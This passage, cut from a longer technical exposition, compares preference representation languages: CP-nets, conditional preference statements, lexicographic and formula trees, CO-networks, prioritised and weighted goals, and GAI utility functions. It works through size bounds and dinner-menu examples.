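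The true maximum is 143 rows, slightly below 160. If the features of an acyclic net are ordered so that parents come first, the first feature has no parents, the second has at most one and the third has at most two, so the maximum is 1 + 2 + 4 + 17 × 8 = 143. The same calculation for other limits shows how quickly the tables grow.

| Most parents allowed per feature | Most rows in a net of 20 binary features |
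|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 39 |
| 3 | 143 |
| 5 | 511 |
| 10 | 11,263 |
| 19 | 1,048,575 |

A single feature with 19 parents has 2^19 = 524,288 rows. Allen, Goldsmith and Mattei note in *Counting, Ranking, and Randomly Generating CP-nets* that, with no limit on parents, the largest acyclic net on n binary features has 2^n − 1 rows, one fewer than the number of outcomes. The arrows take much less space, since one bit for each ordered pair of the 20 features records the whole graph in 380 bits. A CP-net is compact only if every feature depends directly on few others, so most researchers assume a small fixed limit on the number of parents.

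Features with more than two values need larger tables. If a feature has k parents with d values each, its table has d^k rows, and each row must rank all the feature's values. Boutilier and colleagues describe a net for displaying a medical record with six components, such as an X-ray and a physician's notes. The components have 6, 3, 2, 3, 2 and 2 display options, giving 432 possible displays. Full tables would have 42 rows in total. The paper uses only 13 because it covers several cases in one row with conditions such as "the scan is neither hidden nor shown whole", which is a first step towards replacing tables with formulas.

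### Could a cleverer format do better?

A result from learning theory shows that the number of rows is close to the true cost. Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles (2018), in *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks*, calculated the VC dimension of classes of CP-nets. Here it is the largest number of comparisons, each between two outcomes that differ in one feature, on which the nets of a class can produce every possible pattern of answers. For all acyclic nets on n binary features it is 2^n − 1. With at most k parents per feature it is at least

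(n − k) × 2^k + 2^k − 1,

which for 20 features and three parents is 143, the same as the maximum number of rows. The reason for the match is that every row of the largest net can be set either way without affecting the others, and for each row there is a pair of outcomes whose comparison depends on that row alone.

If 143 comparisons can come out in all 2^143 ways, the class contains at least 2^143 different relations. By the same counting of strings as for rankings, any encoding then needs at least 143 bits for at least one of them. The simple format's 460 bits are therefore within a factor of about three of the smallest possible worst-case size. Without a limit on parents, the lower bound for 20 features is 1,048,575 bits. Using formulas instead of tables can shorten many individual nets, but no format can shorten every net.

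The VC dimension also sets a minimum on the number of questions a program needs to learn a net. The program may ask the person to compare two outcomes, or propose a whole net and ask for a counterexample. By a classical result that Alanazi and colleagues cite, the program needs at least log2(4/3) × 143 questions in the worst case, which rounds up to 60.

### What CP-nets cannot express

A full table ranks the values of its feature in every row, so any two outcomes that differ in a single feature are comparable. Many relations lack this property. The second guest from the first section has no view on meat versus fish, so mr and fr are incomparable for that guest, although they differ only in the dish. Boutilier and colleagues and Alanazi and colleagues also consider incomplete tables, which allow such incomparability. If the row for the main dish is blank, the only flips are mw → mr and fr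 → fw, which give exactly the second guest's relation.

Declaring the two dishes equally good would create a contradiction. "Meat and fish are equally good, all else being equal" makes mr tie with fr and mw tie with fw. Together with the two wine preferences, this gives mr ≻ mw ~ fw ≻ fr ~ mr, so mr is better than itself. Boutilier and colleagues show that a tie between two values does not cause this problem if the tables of the feature's children have the same rankings for both values.

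An acyclic CP-net with full tables always has exactly one optimal outcome. A CP-net can therefore represent a relation with two or more optimal outcomes only if its tables have blank rows or its graph has a cycle.

The second major gap is that a CP-net cannot directly state that one variable matters more than another. Consider a guest who always prefers meat to fish and red wine to white, and who cares more about the dish. This guest's ranking is mr, mw, fr, fw. The ranking is simple, but Ben Amor and colleagues use one of the same form as an example of a ranking that no CP-net can produce. The tables must rank meat above fish and red above white in every row, so the net is equivalent to the one without arrows, which leaves mw and fr incomparable. A net can give the dish priority over the wine only by making the preferred wine depend on the dish, but this guest prefers red with either dish.

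If a CP-net produces a complete ranking, neighbouring outcomes in that ranking differ in exactly one feature. Each outcome must be one improving flip away from the outcome just above it, since no third outcome lies between them. The ranking mr, mw, fw, fr meets this condition, while mr, mw, fr, fw does not, because mw and fr differ in two features. TCP-nets extend CP-nets with arrows that mark one feature as more important than another. *A Knowledge Compilation Map for Conditional Preference Statements-based Languages* (Fargier and Mengin, 2021) describes a CP-net as a set of statements that each change one feature and hold all others fixed, and importance as requiring statements that let other features vary.

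### How many CP-nets there are

There are 12 acyclic CP-nets over two binary features, such as a dish and a wine. Four have no arrows, since each feature's values can be ranked in two ways. Four have an arrow from the dish to the wine, since there are two possible tables for the dish and two for the wine in which the dish makes a difference. The other four have the reverse arrow. By comparison, there are 24 rankings and 219 strict partial orders of the four outcomes. The eight nets with an arrow each produce a different complete ranking, so they cover a third of the 24. The four without arrows each leave one pair of outcomes incomparable.

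In *Uniform Random Generation and Dominance Testing for CP-Nets*, Allen, Goldsmith and colleagues (2017) extended this count to seven features. For each acyclic graph, they multiply the numbers of possible tables for its features, then they sum the products over all graphs. They exclude tables in which a parent makes no difference, because including them would count some relations more than once. A binary feature has 2 admissible tables if it has no parents, 2 with one parent, 10 with two, 218 with three and 64,594 with four.

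| Binary features | Acyclic CP-nets | Rankings | Strict orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 12 | 24 | 219 |
| 3 | 488 | 40,320 | 431,723,379 |
| 4 | 481,776 | 2.1 × 10^13 | 8.3 × 10^28 |
| 5 | 157,549,032,992 | 2.6 × 10^35 | over 10^77 |

There are 4.1 × 10^21 possible CP-nets on six features and 5.2 × 10^41 on seven. Identifying one of the nets on seven features takes 139 bits. The largest of them has 127 table rows at one bit each, so even with an ideal code nearly all the bits go to the tables. Identifying one ranking of the same 128 outcomes takes 717 bits.

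Whether or not its graph has loops, a CP-net's tables specify preferences only between outcomes that differ in one feature. With 20 features there are 20 × 2^19 = 10,485,760 such pairs of outcomes, so CP-nets with full tables describe at most 2^10,485,760 relations. There are about 2^19,458,756 rankings, so these CP-nets can describe fewer than one in 2^8,900,000 of them.

Most of the nets in these counts are not compact. Of the 488 nets on three features, 240 have all three possible arrows. Allen and colleagues compare two graphs on five features. The chain has 32 nets, while the graph in which one feature has the other four as parents has over a million. A net drawn at random from all acyclic nets therefore tends to have large tables.

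A CP-net also tends to rank most pairs of outcomes. Allen and colleagues checked every pair in every net with up to four features. Their totals imply that the nets leave on average 6 per cent of pairs incomparable with two features, 11 per cent with three and 16 per cent with four. Nets with few arrows leave many more pairs incomparable. A net with n features and no arrows describes preferences like those of the guest with 20 wishes, and it ranks only 3^n − 2^n of the 2^(n−1) × (2^n − 1) pairs. Such a net leaves 46 per cent of pairs incomparable with four features and more than 99 per cent with 20.

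## How do conditional statements and lexicographic trees encode preferences?

A CP-net can compare outcomes that differ in several features only through chains of single-feature flips, so it leaves many pairs unranked when the features do not depend on one another. Two families of languages can rank such pairs. One uses richer statements, which can change several features at once or let some vary freely. The other arranges the features in a tree by importance. Both can express ties, so this section allows ties.

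### The general statement

Fargier and Mengin build their comparison of languages on a general form of conditional preference statement, which extends one that Nic Wilson introduced in 2004:

α | V : w ≥ w′

This means "if α holds, w is at least as good as w′, whatever the values of V, all else being equal". It has three components:

- The condition α is a logical formula about some of the features.
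- The swapped features are those to which w and w′ give values, and w and w′ must differ on every one of them.
- The free features, V, may take any values in either outcome.

No feature may play two of these roles. The statement ranks outcome o at least as high as o′ if o has the values w, o′ has the values w′, both satisfy α, and the two agree on every feature that is neither swapped nor free. Such a pair is a worsening swap. A set of statements ranks o at least as high as o′ if a chain of worsening swaps leads from o down to o′.

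Because the statements use ≥, a loop of swaps produces a tie instead of a contradiction. For the guest who wants the wine to suit the dish and the dish to clash with the wine, all four dinners are therefore equally good. Fargier and Mengin call a set of statements linearisable if no two different outcomes tie. They avoid the usual word, "consistent", because ties are a fault only if the person meant to describe a strict order.

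Their main example, adapted from Wilson, is a holiday with three features: when to leave (now or later), which of three cities to visit, and whether to fly or drive. The traveller makes five statements:

1. Now is better than later, whatever the city and the transport.
2. City 3 is better than city 1, and city 1 is better than city 2, all else being equal.
3. If leaving now, flying is better than driving, all else being equal.
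4. If leaving now, flying to city 1 is better than driving to city 3.
5. If leaving later, driving is better than flying, whatever the city.

The 12 possible holidays form 66 pairs. The statements rank 57 pairs directly, and chains of swaps rank seven more. The other two pairs are incomparable. If the traveller leaves now, the statements do not determine whether flying to city 2 is better than driving to city 3 or driving to city 1.

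Statement 4 changes two features at once. Without it, we would know that the traveller prefers flying to driving and city 3 to city 1, but not which preference matters more when the two conflict.

### Free features express importance

Statement 1 has two free features, so it ranks all six holidays that start now above all six that start later, a total of 36 pairs. With "all else being equal" in place of "whatever the city and the transport", it would rank only six pairs. The difference grows quickly with the number of features. If dinners have 20 binary features, "meat rather than fish, all else being equal" ranks 2^19 pairs, about half a million, while "meat rather than fish, whatever the rest" ranks 2^38, about 275 billion.

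A statement with free features therefore says that the swapped features matter more than the free ones. Consider again the guest who always prefers meat to fish and red wine to white, and who cares more about the dish. No CP-net can produce this guest's ranking, which is mr, mw, fr, fw, but two statements can:

- m ≥ f, whatever the wine;
- r ≥ w, all else being equal.

Some rankings need statements that swap several features. Suppose another guest cares most about whether the wine suits the dish, and only then prefers meat, which gives the ranking mr, fw, mw, fr. Statements that swap one feature can rank the four pairs of dinners that differ in one feature, but they do not rank mr against fw or mw against fr. The statement "meat, whatever the wine" would put mr above fw, but it would also wrongly put mw above fw. Ranking mr above fw therefore requires a statement that swaps both features,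 mr ≥ fw.

With no limit on the number of swapped features, the language can express any preorder, because one can write a separate statement for each pair. The condition fixes the values that the two outcomes share, and the remaining features are swapped. For example, the pair (mr, mw) becomes "if meat, r ≥ w". The condition is necessary because "r ≥ w" alone would also imply fr ≥ fw, though the formula that Fargier and Mengin print omits the condition. Writing one statement per pair is the same as listing the pairs explicitly, so the language saves space only when each statement covers many pairs.

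### Related languages

Several established languages restrict the general statement.

In a CP-net, each statement swaps one feature, has no free features, and has a condition that gives a value to every parent of the swapped feature. For each feature, the statements must also rank all its values under every combination of its parents' values.

The statements in a generalised CP-net also swap one feature at a time and have no free features, but their conditions can be any formula and do not have to cover every case. Two statements can therefore replace the four rows of the shirt's table in the evening-dress example: "if jacket and trousers match, red is better than white" and "if they differ, white is better than red".

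In Wilson's 2004 language, each statement swaps the value of one feature and can leave any number of other features free. Its condition is a list of values joined by "and".

TCP-nets, which Brafman, Domshlak and Shimony (2011) present in *On Graphical Modeling of Preference and Importance*, add two kinds of link to a CP-net. An importance arrow from X to Y means that if two outcomes differ only in X and Y, the one with the better value of X is preferred. An undirected link has a table showing which of the two features matters more in which circumstances. For example, a traveller may care more about journey length than airline when giving a talk the next day, and more about the airline otherwise. Bienvenu, Lang and Wilson (2010), in *From Preference Logics to Preference Languages, and Back*, note that a TCP-net corresponds to statements with one swapped feature and at most one free feature.

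The evening dress shows what one importance arrow adds. The CP-net for jacket, trousers and shirt ranks 24 of the 28 pairs of outfits. Adding an arrow from jacket to trousers raises this to 27. The last pair consists of

- a black jacket, white trousers and a red shirt, and
- a white jacket, black trousers and a white shirt.

These outfits differ in all three features, but a TCP-net compares the importance of only two features at a time. A statement that leaves two features free, "black jacket rather than white, whatever the trousers and shirt", would rank them. Brafman and colleagues deliberately excluded larger comparisons because they thought people do not find them natural and that allowing them would make reasoning much slower.

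Conditional importance networks (CI-nets) describe preferences over sets of goods. *Conditional Importance Networks* (Bouveret, Endriss and Lang, 2009) assumes that a set is always better than any smaller set it contains, so a CI-net doesn't need to state that having a good is better than not having it. A typical statement is "if I have a but neither b nor c, I would rather have d than e and f together, all else being equal". In the general language, this statement has three swapped features, no free features and a list of values as its condition. CI-nets can express every strict order in which adding goods always makes a set better. The proof uses one statement for each pair of sets X ≻ Y in which X does not contain Y. CI-nets can no longer express all these orders if their statements may compare only small sets. For example, with n goods, one good may be worth more than all the others together,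 and only a statement that compares it with the n − 1 others can express this.

Bienvenu and colleagues bring all these languages into one logic. Its statements have the form "α is better than β, with F fixed", where α and β are formulas. F lists what must stay the same instead of what may vary, and it can contain formulas as well as features. For example, a shopper would rather have both an outgoing and a return flight than neither, and rather have neither than only one, whatever else is in the basket. The logic also allows "not", "or" and "if … then" between statements, so it can express that if someone prefers a mild curry to a hot one, they prefer a hot one to a very hot one. A formula of this kind can be true of many relations without selecting one, so it does not encode a preference relation. Formulas that join statements only with "and" avoid this problem because, if any relation satisfies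 them, there is a smallest one that does.

### Lexicographic preference trees

A dictionary orders words by the first letter at which they differ. A lexicographic preference tree, or LP-tree, similarly orders outcomes by the most important feature on which they differ. It is more general than dictionary order because both the preferred value of a feature and the order of importance may depend on the values of more important features.

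In the simplest lexicographic trees, each node holds one feature and each feature appears once on every branch, with the most important at the root. A node may have one child for all values of its feature or a separate child for each value. Each node has a local table that ranks its feature's values, and the ranking may depend on the values of features above it. To compare two outcomes, a program starts at the root and follows the branch they share until it reaches a node where their values differ. The outcome whose value ranks higher in that node's table is preferred.

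An LP-tree for the original dinner ranking has two nodes:

1. The root is the main dish, with m ≥ f.
2. Its only child is the wine, with r ≥ w if the dish is meat and w ≥ r if it is fish.

The dinners mw and fr differ at the root, so mw is preferred whatever the wine table contains. The dinners fw and fr both have fish, so the program compares the wines, and the row for fish puts fw first. The resulting order is mr, mw, fw, fr.

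If the guest prefers red with either dish, the wine table shrinks to one row and the order becomes mr, mw, fr, fw, which is still a complete ranking. The same simplification lost a comparison in the CP-net, but in an LP-tree the order of the nodes still gives the dish priority. Storing the order of importance takes little space when that order is fixed. For 20 independent wishes, an LP-tree needs 20 bits for the preferred values and 62 bits for the order of importance. With these 82 bits it ranks every pair of dinners, whereas the corresponding CP-net needs only the 20 bits for preferred values but leaves nearly all pairs incomparable.

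The preference test is fast because a branch contains each feature at most once. With 20 features, a program visits at most 20 nodes, and at each one it only compares two values and finds the right row. LP-trees are therefore a P-representation.

### Why LP-trees can still be very large

The size of an LP-tree depends on how much its branches have in common. *Human-In-The-Loop Learning of Qualitative Preference Models* (2019) distinguishes three cases. If every branch has the same order of importance and the same preferred values, the tree collapses to a list of features with one preferred value each. If only the order of importance is the same, it collapses to a list of features with conditional tables, like those of a CP-net. If the order of importance depends on earlier values, the tree does not collapse to a list.

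This third case occurs in ordinary preferences. *Learning Conditionally Lexicographic Preference Relations* (Booth, Chevaleyre et al., 2010) describes a customer who wants a laptop rather than a desktop above all else. Colour matters next if the computer is a laptop, and the optical drive matters next if it is a desktop, so the tree has to split below its root. If every node splits this way, the number of nodes doubles at each level, and a tree with n binary features has 2^n − 1 nodes, or 1,048,575 for 20 features.

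Counting the trees shows how much of this size is unavoidable. At depth k, a fully split tree has 2^k nodes. Each holds one of the n − k remaining features and prefers one of its two values. Liu and Truszczynski (2015), in *Reasoning with Preference Trees over Combinatorial Domains*, multiply these choices to get the number of LP-trees:

G(n) = (2n)^1 × (2(n − 1))^2 × (2(n − 2))^4 × … × 2^(2^(n−1))

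This gives 16 trees for two features, 1,536 for three and about 19 million for four. Different trees produce different rankings, so LP-trees cover 16 of the 24 rankings of four dinners, but only about one in 26 of the 40,320 rankings with three features. For 20 features, log2 G(20) is about 1.8 million, so any encoding needs at least that many bits for some LP-tree, roughly a tenth of what an arbitrary ranking needs. Liu and Truszczynski therefore describe LP-trees written out in full as impractical.

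LP-trees can produce every ranking of four dinners except the eight in which the two best dinners differ in both features. The guest who cares most about whether the wine suits the dish has such a ranking. Neither feature can be at the root, because the guest's preference between meat and fish depends on the wine, and the preference between red and white depends on the dish.

Fargier and Mengin's version of LP-trees solves this by letting a node hold several features and rank their combinations. A single node with dish and wine can then list the four dinners in order. Their holiday example also needs such a node. The root is the time of departure. If the traveller leaves later, the next node is transport, followed by city. If the traveller leaves now, one node holds both city and transport, because a city-first tree would put driving to city 3 above flying to city 1, and a transport-first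 tree would rank the two pairs that the traveller left open. *The complexity of unsupervised learning of lexicographic preferences* (2022) uses a similar tree but requires each node to rank all its combinations, so no pairs are left open.

Larger nodes let LP-trees express more preference relations but require larger tables. If the root holds all the features, its table lists every outcome, so LP-trees without a limit on node size can express any preorder. Limiting each node to k features keeps each table small but excludes some relations that a limit of k + 1 would allow.

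### Trees of formulas

Preference trees, or P-trees, which Fraser introduced in the 1990s, put a logical formula at each node instead of a feature. Outcomes that satisfy the formula go left, and the others go right. Each outcome ends at a leaf, and leaves farther left hold better outcomes. Outcomes at the same leaf are equally good. To compare two outcomes, a program finds the first formula that only one of them satisfies, so it evaluates at most as many formulas as the height of the tree.

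For the guest who cares most about whether the wine suits the dish, the root tests whether it does, and both children test whether the dish is meat. From left to right, the leaves are mr, fw, mw and fr.

The root's two children are identical, so only one needs to be stored. Liu and Truszczynski define a compact form in which a node with two identical subtrees has a single edge pointing straight down to one copy. If one side of a node is a leaf, the compact form keeps only the edge to the other side. A tree with the same 20 questions in the same order on every branch has 1,048,575 nodes in full and 20 in compact form.

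Sharing subtrees also helps when the order of importance varies a little. In Liu and Truszczynski's example, a holiday-maker cares most about the activity, preferring hiking to water sports, and next about the season, preferring summer to winter. Destination then matters more than means of travel for summer holidays, and less for winter ones. The full LP-tree has 15 nodes. The compact tree has only six, because it stores the part below the root once for both hiking and water sports.

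The smallest tree sometimes includes leaves that no outcome can reach. In one of Liu and Truszczynski's examples, a full tree has seven nodes, including three such leaves. Removing those leaves makes the two halves of the tree different and reduces it to four nodes, whereas keeping them lets the halves share nodes and reduces it to three. They conjecture that deciding whether a P-tree has a compact form of a given size is NP-complete.

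P-trees can express any ranking with ties. To build one, we take the better half of the groups of equally good outcomes, write a formula that exactly those outcomes satisfy, put it at the root, and repeat on each half. With n binary features, the tree has a depth of at most n. However, the formulas may be very large, and building them requires the full ranking. P-trees are useful when each formula mentions only one or two features, as Liu and Truszczynski expect of people's real preferences. They cannot express incomparability, since outcomes at the same leaf are equally good and outcomes at different leaves are ranked. An LP-tree in Fargier and Mengin's sense can express it, because a local table may leave values unranked. For the guest with no view on meat versus fish, the root table is empty and the wine table below it has its usual two rows.

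### Storing only the best value

Some programs only need to find the best outcome that fits certain choices, as when an online car configurator completes a half-specified car. Gimenez and Mengin (2023) designed conditional-optimality networks, or CO-networks, for this purpose in *Conditionally Acyclic CO-Networks for Efficient Preferential Optimization*. A CO-network has a graph and tables like a CP-net, but each row contains only the best value of the feature instead of ranking them all. This reduces a row from 22 bits to four for a feature with ten values, but saves nothing for a binary feature, because the best value determines the ranking.

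Omitting the lower ranks can also remove arrows. One of their examples fits a dinner with three possible dishes and the ranking

meat with red, meat with white, pasta with white, fish with white, fish with red, pasta with red.

A CP-net for this ranking has a loop because the preferred wine depends on the dish and the order of the dishes depends on the wine. Fish beats pasta with red but loses to it with white. Meat is still the best dish with either wine, so the CO-network needs only the arrow from dish to wine and four entries: meat as the best dish, red for meat, white for fish and white for pasta.

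To complete an order, a program goes through the features, parents before children. It keeps any value the customer has fixed and otherwise takes the best value from the table. If the customer insists on fish, the program adds white wine. If the kitchen runs out of meat, though, the network does not specify whether pasta or fish is the next best choice.

The method also works for some nets with loops. Gimenez and Mengin describe a CP-net over features A, B and C in which B and C depend on each other. For one value of A, the best value of B is fixed and C depends on B. For the other value, the best value of C is fixed and B depends on C. Once A has a value, the loop disappears and the method can continue. They call a CP-net conditionally acyclic if some LP-tree agrees with every comparison the net makes. They prove that these are exactly the nets on which the method can always finish. In the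 example, the net has three nodes, while the matching LP-tree has five because B and C appear in a different order on each branch. In general, a conditionally acyclic net has n nodes, but the tree can have on the order of 2^n.

Gimenez and Mengin also tested how much regularity CO-networks capture in real choices, using three sales histories from the car maker Renault with 44 to 87 features per car. They encoded each car by listing only the features whose values differ from the one the network ranks best given the earlier features. This shortened the data by 97.0 to 97.7 per cent, close to the 97.9 to 98.0 per cent of the best general-purpose compression program they tried. Networks without arrows shortened it by 91 to 93 per cent, so encoding the dependences between features cut the remaining length by nearly two thirds. The comparison with the compression program somewhat favours the networks,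 since their code lengths come from a formula that ignores file-format overheads. Sales reflect prices and availability as well as preferences, but the result suggests that car buyers' choices have the kind of structure these languages exploit.

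## How do goals, weights and utility functions encode preferences?

The languages in the previous section compare outcomes with one another. People also describe what they want more directly, as a list of goals such as meat, a suitable wine and some music, and a program can then judge each dinner by the goals it satisfies. *Expressive Power and Succinctness of Propositional Languages for Preference Representation* (Coste-Marquis, Lang and colleagues, 2004) surveys the main rules for doing this. This section again allows ties between outcomes.

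### Goals as formulas

A goal is a logical formula over the features, and a goal base is a set of goals with weights or priorities. If m stands for meat and r for red wine, the goal "the wine suits the dish" is m ↔ r, which is true when m and r are both true or both false. One diner in Lang's paper wants white wine if the menu has fish and no meat, wants red if it has meat and no fish, and otherwise has no preference. The goals "if fish and no meat, then white" and "if meat and no fish, then red" express this. On a menu with both fish and meat, either wine satisfies both goals, so the diner doesn't have to state the indifference separately.

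A goal base can also include a constraint, a formula that every possible outcome must satisfy. Coste-Marquis and colleagues give the example of an employer who must hire one or two of three candidates a, b and c. The constraint (a ∨ b ∨ c) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ ¬c) removes two of the eight combinations.

### Penalties and distances

Suppose each goal Gᵢ has a weight cᵢ. The penalty of an outcome is the total weight of the goals it violates:

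p(α) = the sum of cᵢ over all goals Gᵢ that α violates.

The preference test evaluates every formula on both outcomes and returns 1 if p(α) < p(β). Two goals are enough to encode the dinner ranking mr, mw, fw, fr.

| Dinner | Meat (weight 2) | Wine suits dish (weight 1) | Penalty | Weight satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mr | yes | yes | 0 | 3 |
| mw | yes | no | 1 | 2 |
| fw | no | yes | 2 | 1 |
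| fr | no | no | 3 | 0 |

The last two columns always add up to 3, the total weight in the base. Penalizing violated goals therefore gives the same ranking as rewarding satisfied ones, as Uckelman and Endriss (2008) point out in *Preference Modeling by Weighted Goals with Max Aggregation*.

With weights, meeting several minor goals can make up for missing a major one. If meat has weight 3, a suitable wine 2 and music 2, then fish with a suitable wine and music scores 4 and is preferred to meat with neither, which scores 3.

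Penalties treat a near miss like a complete failure. If a guest's only goal is "meat and red wine", the dinners mw, fr and fw all get the same penalty. An alternative is to measure how far an outcome is from satisfying each goal. Let d(α, G) be the smallest number of features that one must change in α to make G true. The total

c₁ × d(α, G₁) + c₂ × d(α, G₂) + …

replaces the penalty, and the outcome with the smaller total is preferred. Now mw and fr are at distance 1 from the goal and fw is at distance 2, so fw comes last. For the two goals in the table, nothing changes, because a single change is enough to satisfy any violated goal. Computing a distance can require a search for the nearest outcome that satisfies the goal, whereas computing a penalty only requires evaluating formulas.

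### Priorities instead of weights

Some people would not give up a major goal for any number of minor ones. Prioritised goals suit them and need no weights. Each goal has a rank, with rank 1 for the most important, and several goals may share a rank. Coste-Marquis and colleagues describe three rules for comparing outcomes α and β:

- **Best-out** compares the most important failures. Let r(α) be the smallest rank of any goal that α violates, or ∞ if it violates none. Then α ≻ β if r(α) > r(β), and the two tie if the values are equal.
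- **Discrimin** sets aside the goals that both outcomes satisfy and those that both violate. If no goals remain, the outcomes tie. Otherwise, α ≻ β if the most important remaining goal that α satisfies has a smaller rank than any that β satisfies. If the best ranks on the two sides are equal, the outcomes are incomparable.
- **Leximin** counts. Let dₖ(α) be the number of goals of rank k that α satisfies. At the smallest k for which dₖ(α) and dₖ(β) differ, the outcome with the larger count is preferred. If they never differ, the outcomes tie.

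If "meat" has rank 1 and "the wine suits the dish" has rank 2, the counts (d₁, d₂) are (1, 1) for mr, (1, 0) for mw, (0, 1) for fw and (0, 0) for fr. Comparing these counts by leximin gives the guest's ranking. Discrimin gives the same result, as it always does when no two goals share a rank.

Best-out does not give the right ranking. The value of r is ∞ for mr, 2 for mw, and 1 for both fw and fr, which tie because the wine no longer counts once a dinner lacks meat. To get the right ranking, best-out needs the goals "meat or white wine", "meat" and "red wine", in that order. Then fr violates the first, fw violates the second but not the first, mw violates only the third, and mr violates none. With k ranks, r can take only k + 1 values, so ranking 2^n outcomes without ties takes at least 2^n − 1 goals.

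The rules differ most when goals share a rank. Suppose the guest with 20 wishes, one per feature, gives all of them rank 1.

- Under best-out, the dinner that grants every wish comes first and the other 1,048,575 dinners tie.
- Under leximin, the guest ranks dinners by the number of wishes granted, so the 184,756 dinners that grant exactly ten all tie.
- Under discrimin, those 184,756 dinners are incomparable, and the whole relation is the one that a CP-net without arrows gives.

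Going from best-out to discrimin to leximin can add strict preferences but never removes or reverses one.

Discrimin can also encode the preferences of the second guest, who wants the wine to suit the dish but has no view on meat versus fish. The base gives rank 1 to both "meat" and "fish", and rank 2 to "the wine suits the dish". A meat dinner and a fish dinner satisfy different goals of rank 1, so they are incomparable. Two meat dinners satisfy the same goal of rank 1, so the one with the suitable wine is preferred. Every dinner satisfies exactly one goal of rank 1, so under leximin the same base puts mr and fw equal first and mw and fr equal last.

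Coste-Marquis and colleagues show that this difference is general. Penalties, distances, best-out and leximin can each express every complete preorder (a ranking with ties) and nothing else, while discrimin can express every preorder, including those with incomparable outcomes. For discrimin, it is enough to have one goal for each outcome β, "the outcome is at least as good as β", with all goals at the same rank. Because preference is transitive, α satisfies every goal that β satisfies exactly when α ≽ β. For penalties, each outcome gets a goal that only it violates, with weights that increase down the ranking. Both constructions use as many goals as there are outcomes, so they are no shorter than a list.

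A program can sometimes work out the priorities itself. Suppose the guest says "ideally meat", "if meat, ideally red" and "if fish, ideally white". System Z (Pearl, 1990) first looks for wishes that some outcome can fulfil without violating any of the others. The dinner mr does this for the first two wishes, but no dinner does it for the third, because every fish dinner violates "ideally meat". The method therefore treats the third wish as a special case and gives it rank 1, and it gives the other two rank 2. Best-out then ranks mr first, mw and fw tied, and fr last, which matches the original ranking except for the tie.

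System Z inherits a weakness of best-out that Coste-Marquis and colleagues call the drowning effect. If the guest adds "ideally music", that wish also gets rank 2. A dinner of fish and white wine already violates a goal of rank 2, so adding music does not make it more preferred.

### Ranking a million outcomes with 20 weights

Suppose there are n goals, one for each feature, with weights 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 2^(n−1). An outcome's score is the sum of the weights of its satisfied goals. If we write 1 for each satisfied goal and 0 for each violated one, with the largest weight on the left, we get the outcome's score in binary. Every whole number from 0 to 2^n − 1 has exactly one such form, so the n goals rank all 2^n outcomes without ties. For 20 features, the largest weight is 524,288 and the scores run from 0 to 1,048,575.

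Each weight is larger than the sum of all the smaller ones (4 is more than 2 + 1), so no number of less important goals can make up for a more important one. This gives the same ranking as leximin with one goal per rank, or an LP-tree with the same order of importance on every branch. Smaller weights would create ties. With weights 3, 2 and 1, the first goal alone ties with the other two together. With weights 1 to 20, the scores can take only 211 different values, so most of the million outcomes must tie with others. The number of bits the large weights take depends on how they are written, as the next section explains.

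This method relies on adding the weights. Uckelman and Endriss study bases in which an outcome's score is instead the largest weight among its satisfied goals. Every score is one of the weights, so 2^n different scores require at least 2^n goals. Under this rule, scoring by satisfied goals and scoring by violated goals can also give different rankings. For the dinner goals with weights 2 and 1, the largest satisfied weight is 2 for both mr and mw, so the two best dinners tie. The largest violated weight is 2 for both fw and fr, so the two worst dinners tie, as they do under best-out.

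### Utility functions as sums of tables

A utility function, which gives better outcomes higher numbers, takes 2^n numbers to write out in full. An additive function u needs only a small table for each feature:

u(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ).

For 20 binary features, that is 40 numbers. The powers-of-two ranking has this form, but the dinner ranking does not. Since mr beats mw, red would need a higher number than white, but since fw beats fr, it would also need a lower one.

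Generalised additive independence (GAI) models allow tables over several features, and the tables may overlap. The additive model is the special case in which every table covers a single feature. *Using and Learning GAI-Decompositions for Representing Ordinal Rankings* (Bigot, Fargier and colleagues, 2012) gives an example with three features: the main dish (beef or fish), the wine (red or white) and the condiment (lemon or mustard). One table covers the main dish and the wine, and the other covers the main dish and the condiment.

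| | Red | White | Lemon | Mustard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beef | 5 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Fish | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |

Beef with red wine and mustard scores 5 + 7 = 12, the highest total, while fish with red wine and mustard scores 1 + 2 = 3, the lowest. The two tables contain eight numbers, as many as a full list of the eight menus, so the split saves nothing at this size. But if 20 binary features form a chain and each table covers two neighbours, the 19 tables contain 76 numbers, while the full list contains 1,048,576.

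The individual entries have little meaning on their own. Subtracting 6 from both beef entries in the condiment table and adding 6 to both beef entries in the wine table leaves every total the same, but in the condiment table beef with mustard falls from 7 to 1, below the 2 for fish with mustard. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, describe utility as flowing from one table to another through the shared feature. The same function can therefore be split in infinitely many ways, so a host cannot fill in the condiment table simply by asking how much a guest likes beef with mustard.

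The decision theorist Fishburn, who introduced the model, found a way to fix one particular split. Choose a default value for each feature, such as white wine and lemon here. The utility of beef with red wine and mustard is then

u(beef, red, lemon) + u(beef, white, mustard) − u(beef, white, lemon) = 8 + 9 − 5 = 12.

The subtraction removes what the first two terms count twice. The utilities of a few outcomes close to the default therefore determine the utilities of all the others and a standard set of tables.

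Fishburn also used lotteries, which assign a probability to each outcome, to identify when such a split exists. A coin toss between mr and fw gives meat half the time and red wine half the time, and so does one between mw and fr. Someone with an additive utility function must therefore be indifferent between the two tosses. The dinner guest prefers the first, in which the wine always suits the dish. In general, u splits into tables over given sets of features exactly when the person is indifferent between any two lotteries that give the same probabilities to the combinations of values within each set.

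Researchers disagree about how often people's preferences over one feature depend on another. *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* (2016) follows the tradition in decision theory of assuming that they do not, on the grounds that this is true in most decision problems. Even under that assumption, an additive function can fail to represent someone's preferences. Suppose someone packing a picnic is always glad to add bread, crackers or soft cheese. They prefer bread alone to crackers alone, but crackers with cheese to bread with cheese. In an additive function, bread would have to be worth both more and less than crackers. A GAI model with a table for crackers and cheese can represent these preferences.

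### Weighted formulas

Uckelman, Chevaleyre and colleagues (2009), in *Representing Utility Functions via Weighted Goals*, define the utility of an outcome as the sum of the weights of the goals it satisfies, and the weights may be negative. For binary features this includes GAI models, because each table entry is a weighted goal such as "fish and white wine, 4". One of their examples concerns three goods, p, q and r. Having one of them is worth 2, and having two or three is worth 3. The goals are

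- p ∨ q ∨ r, with weight 2;
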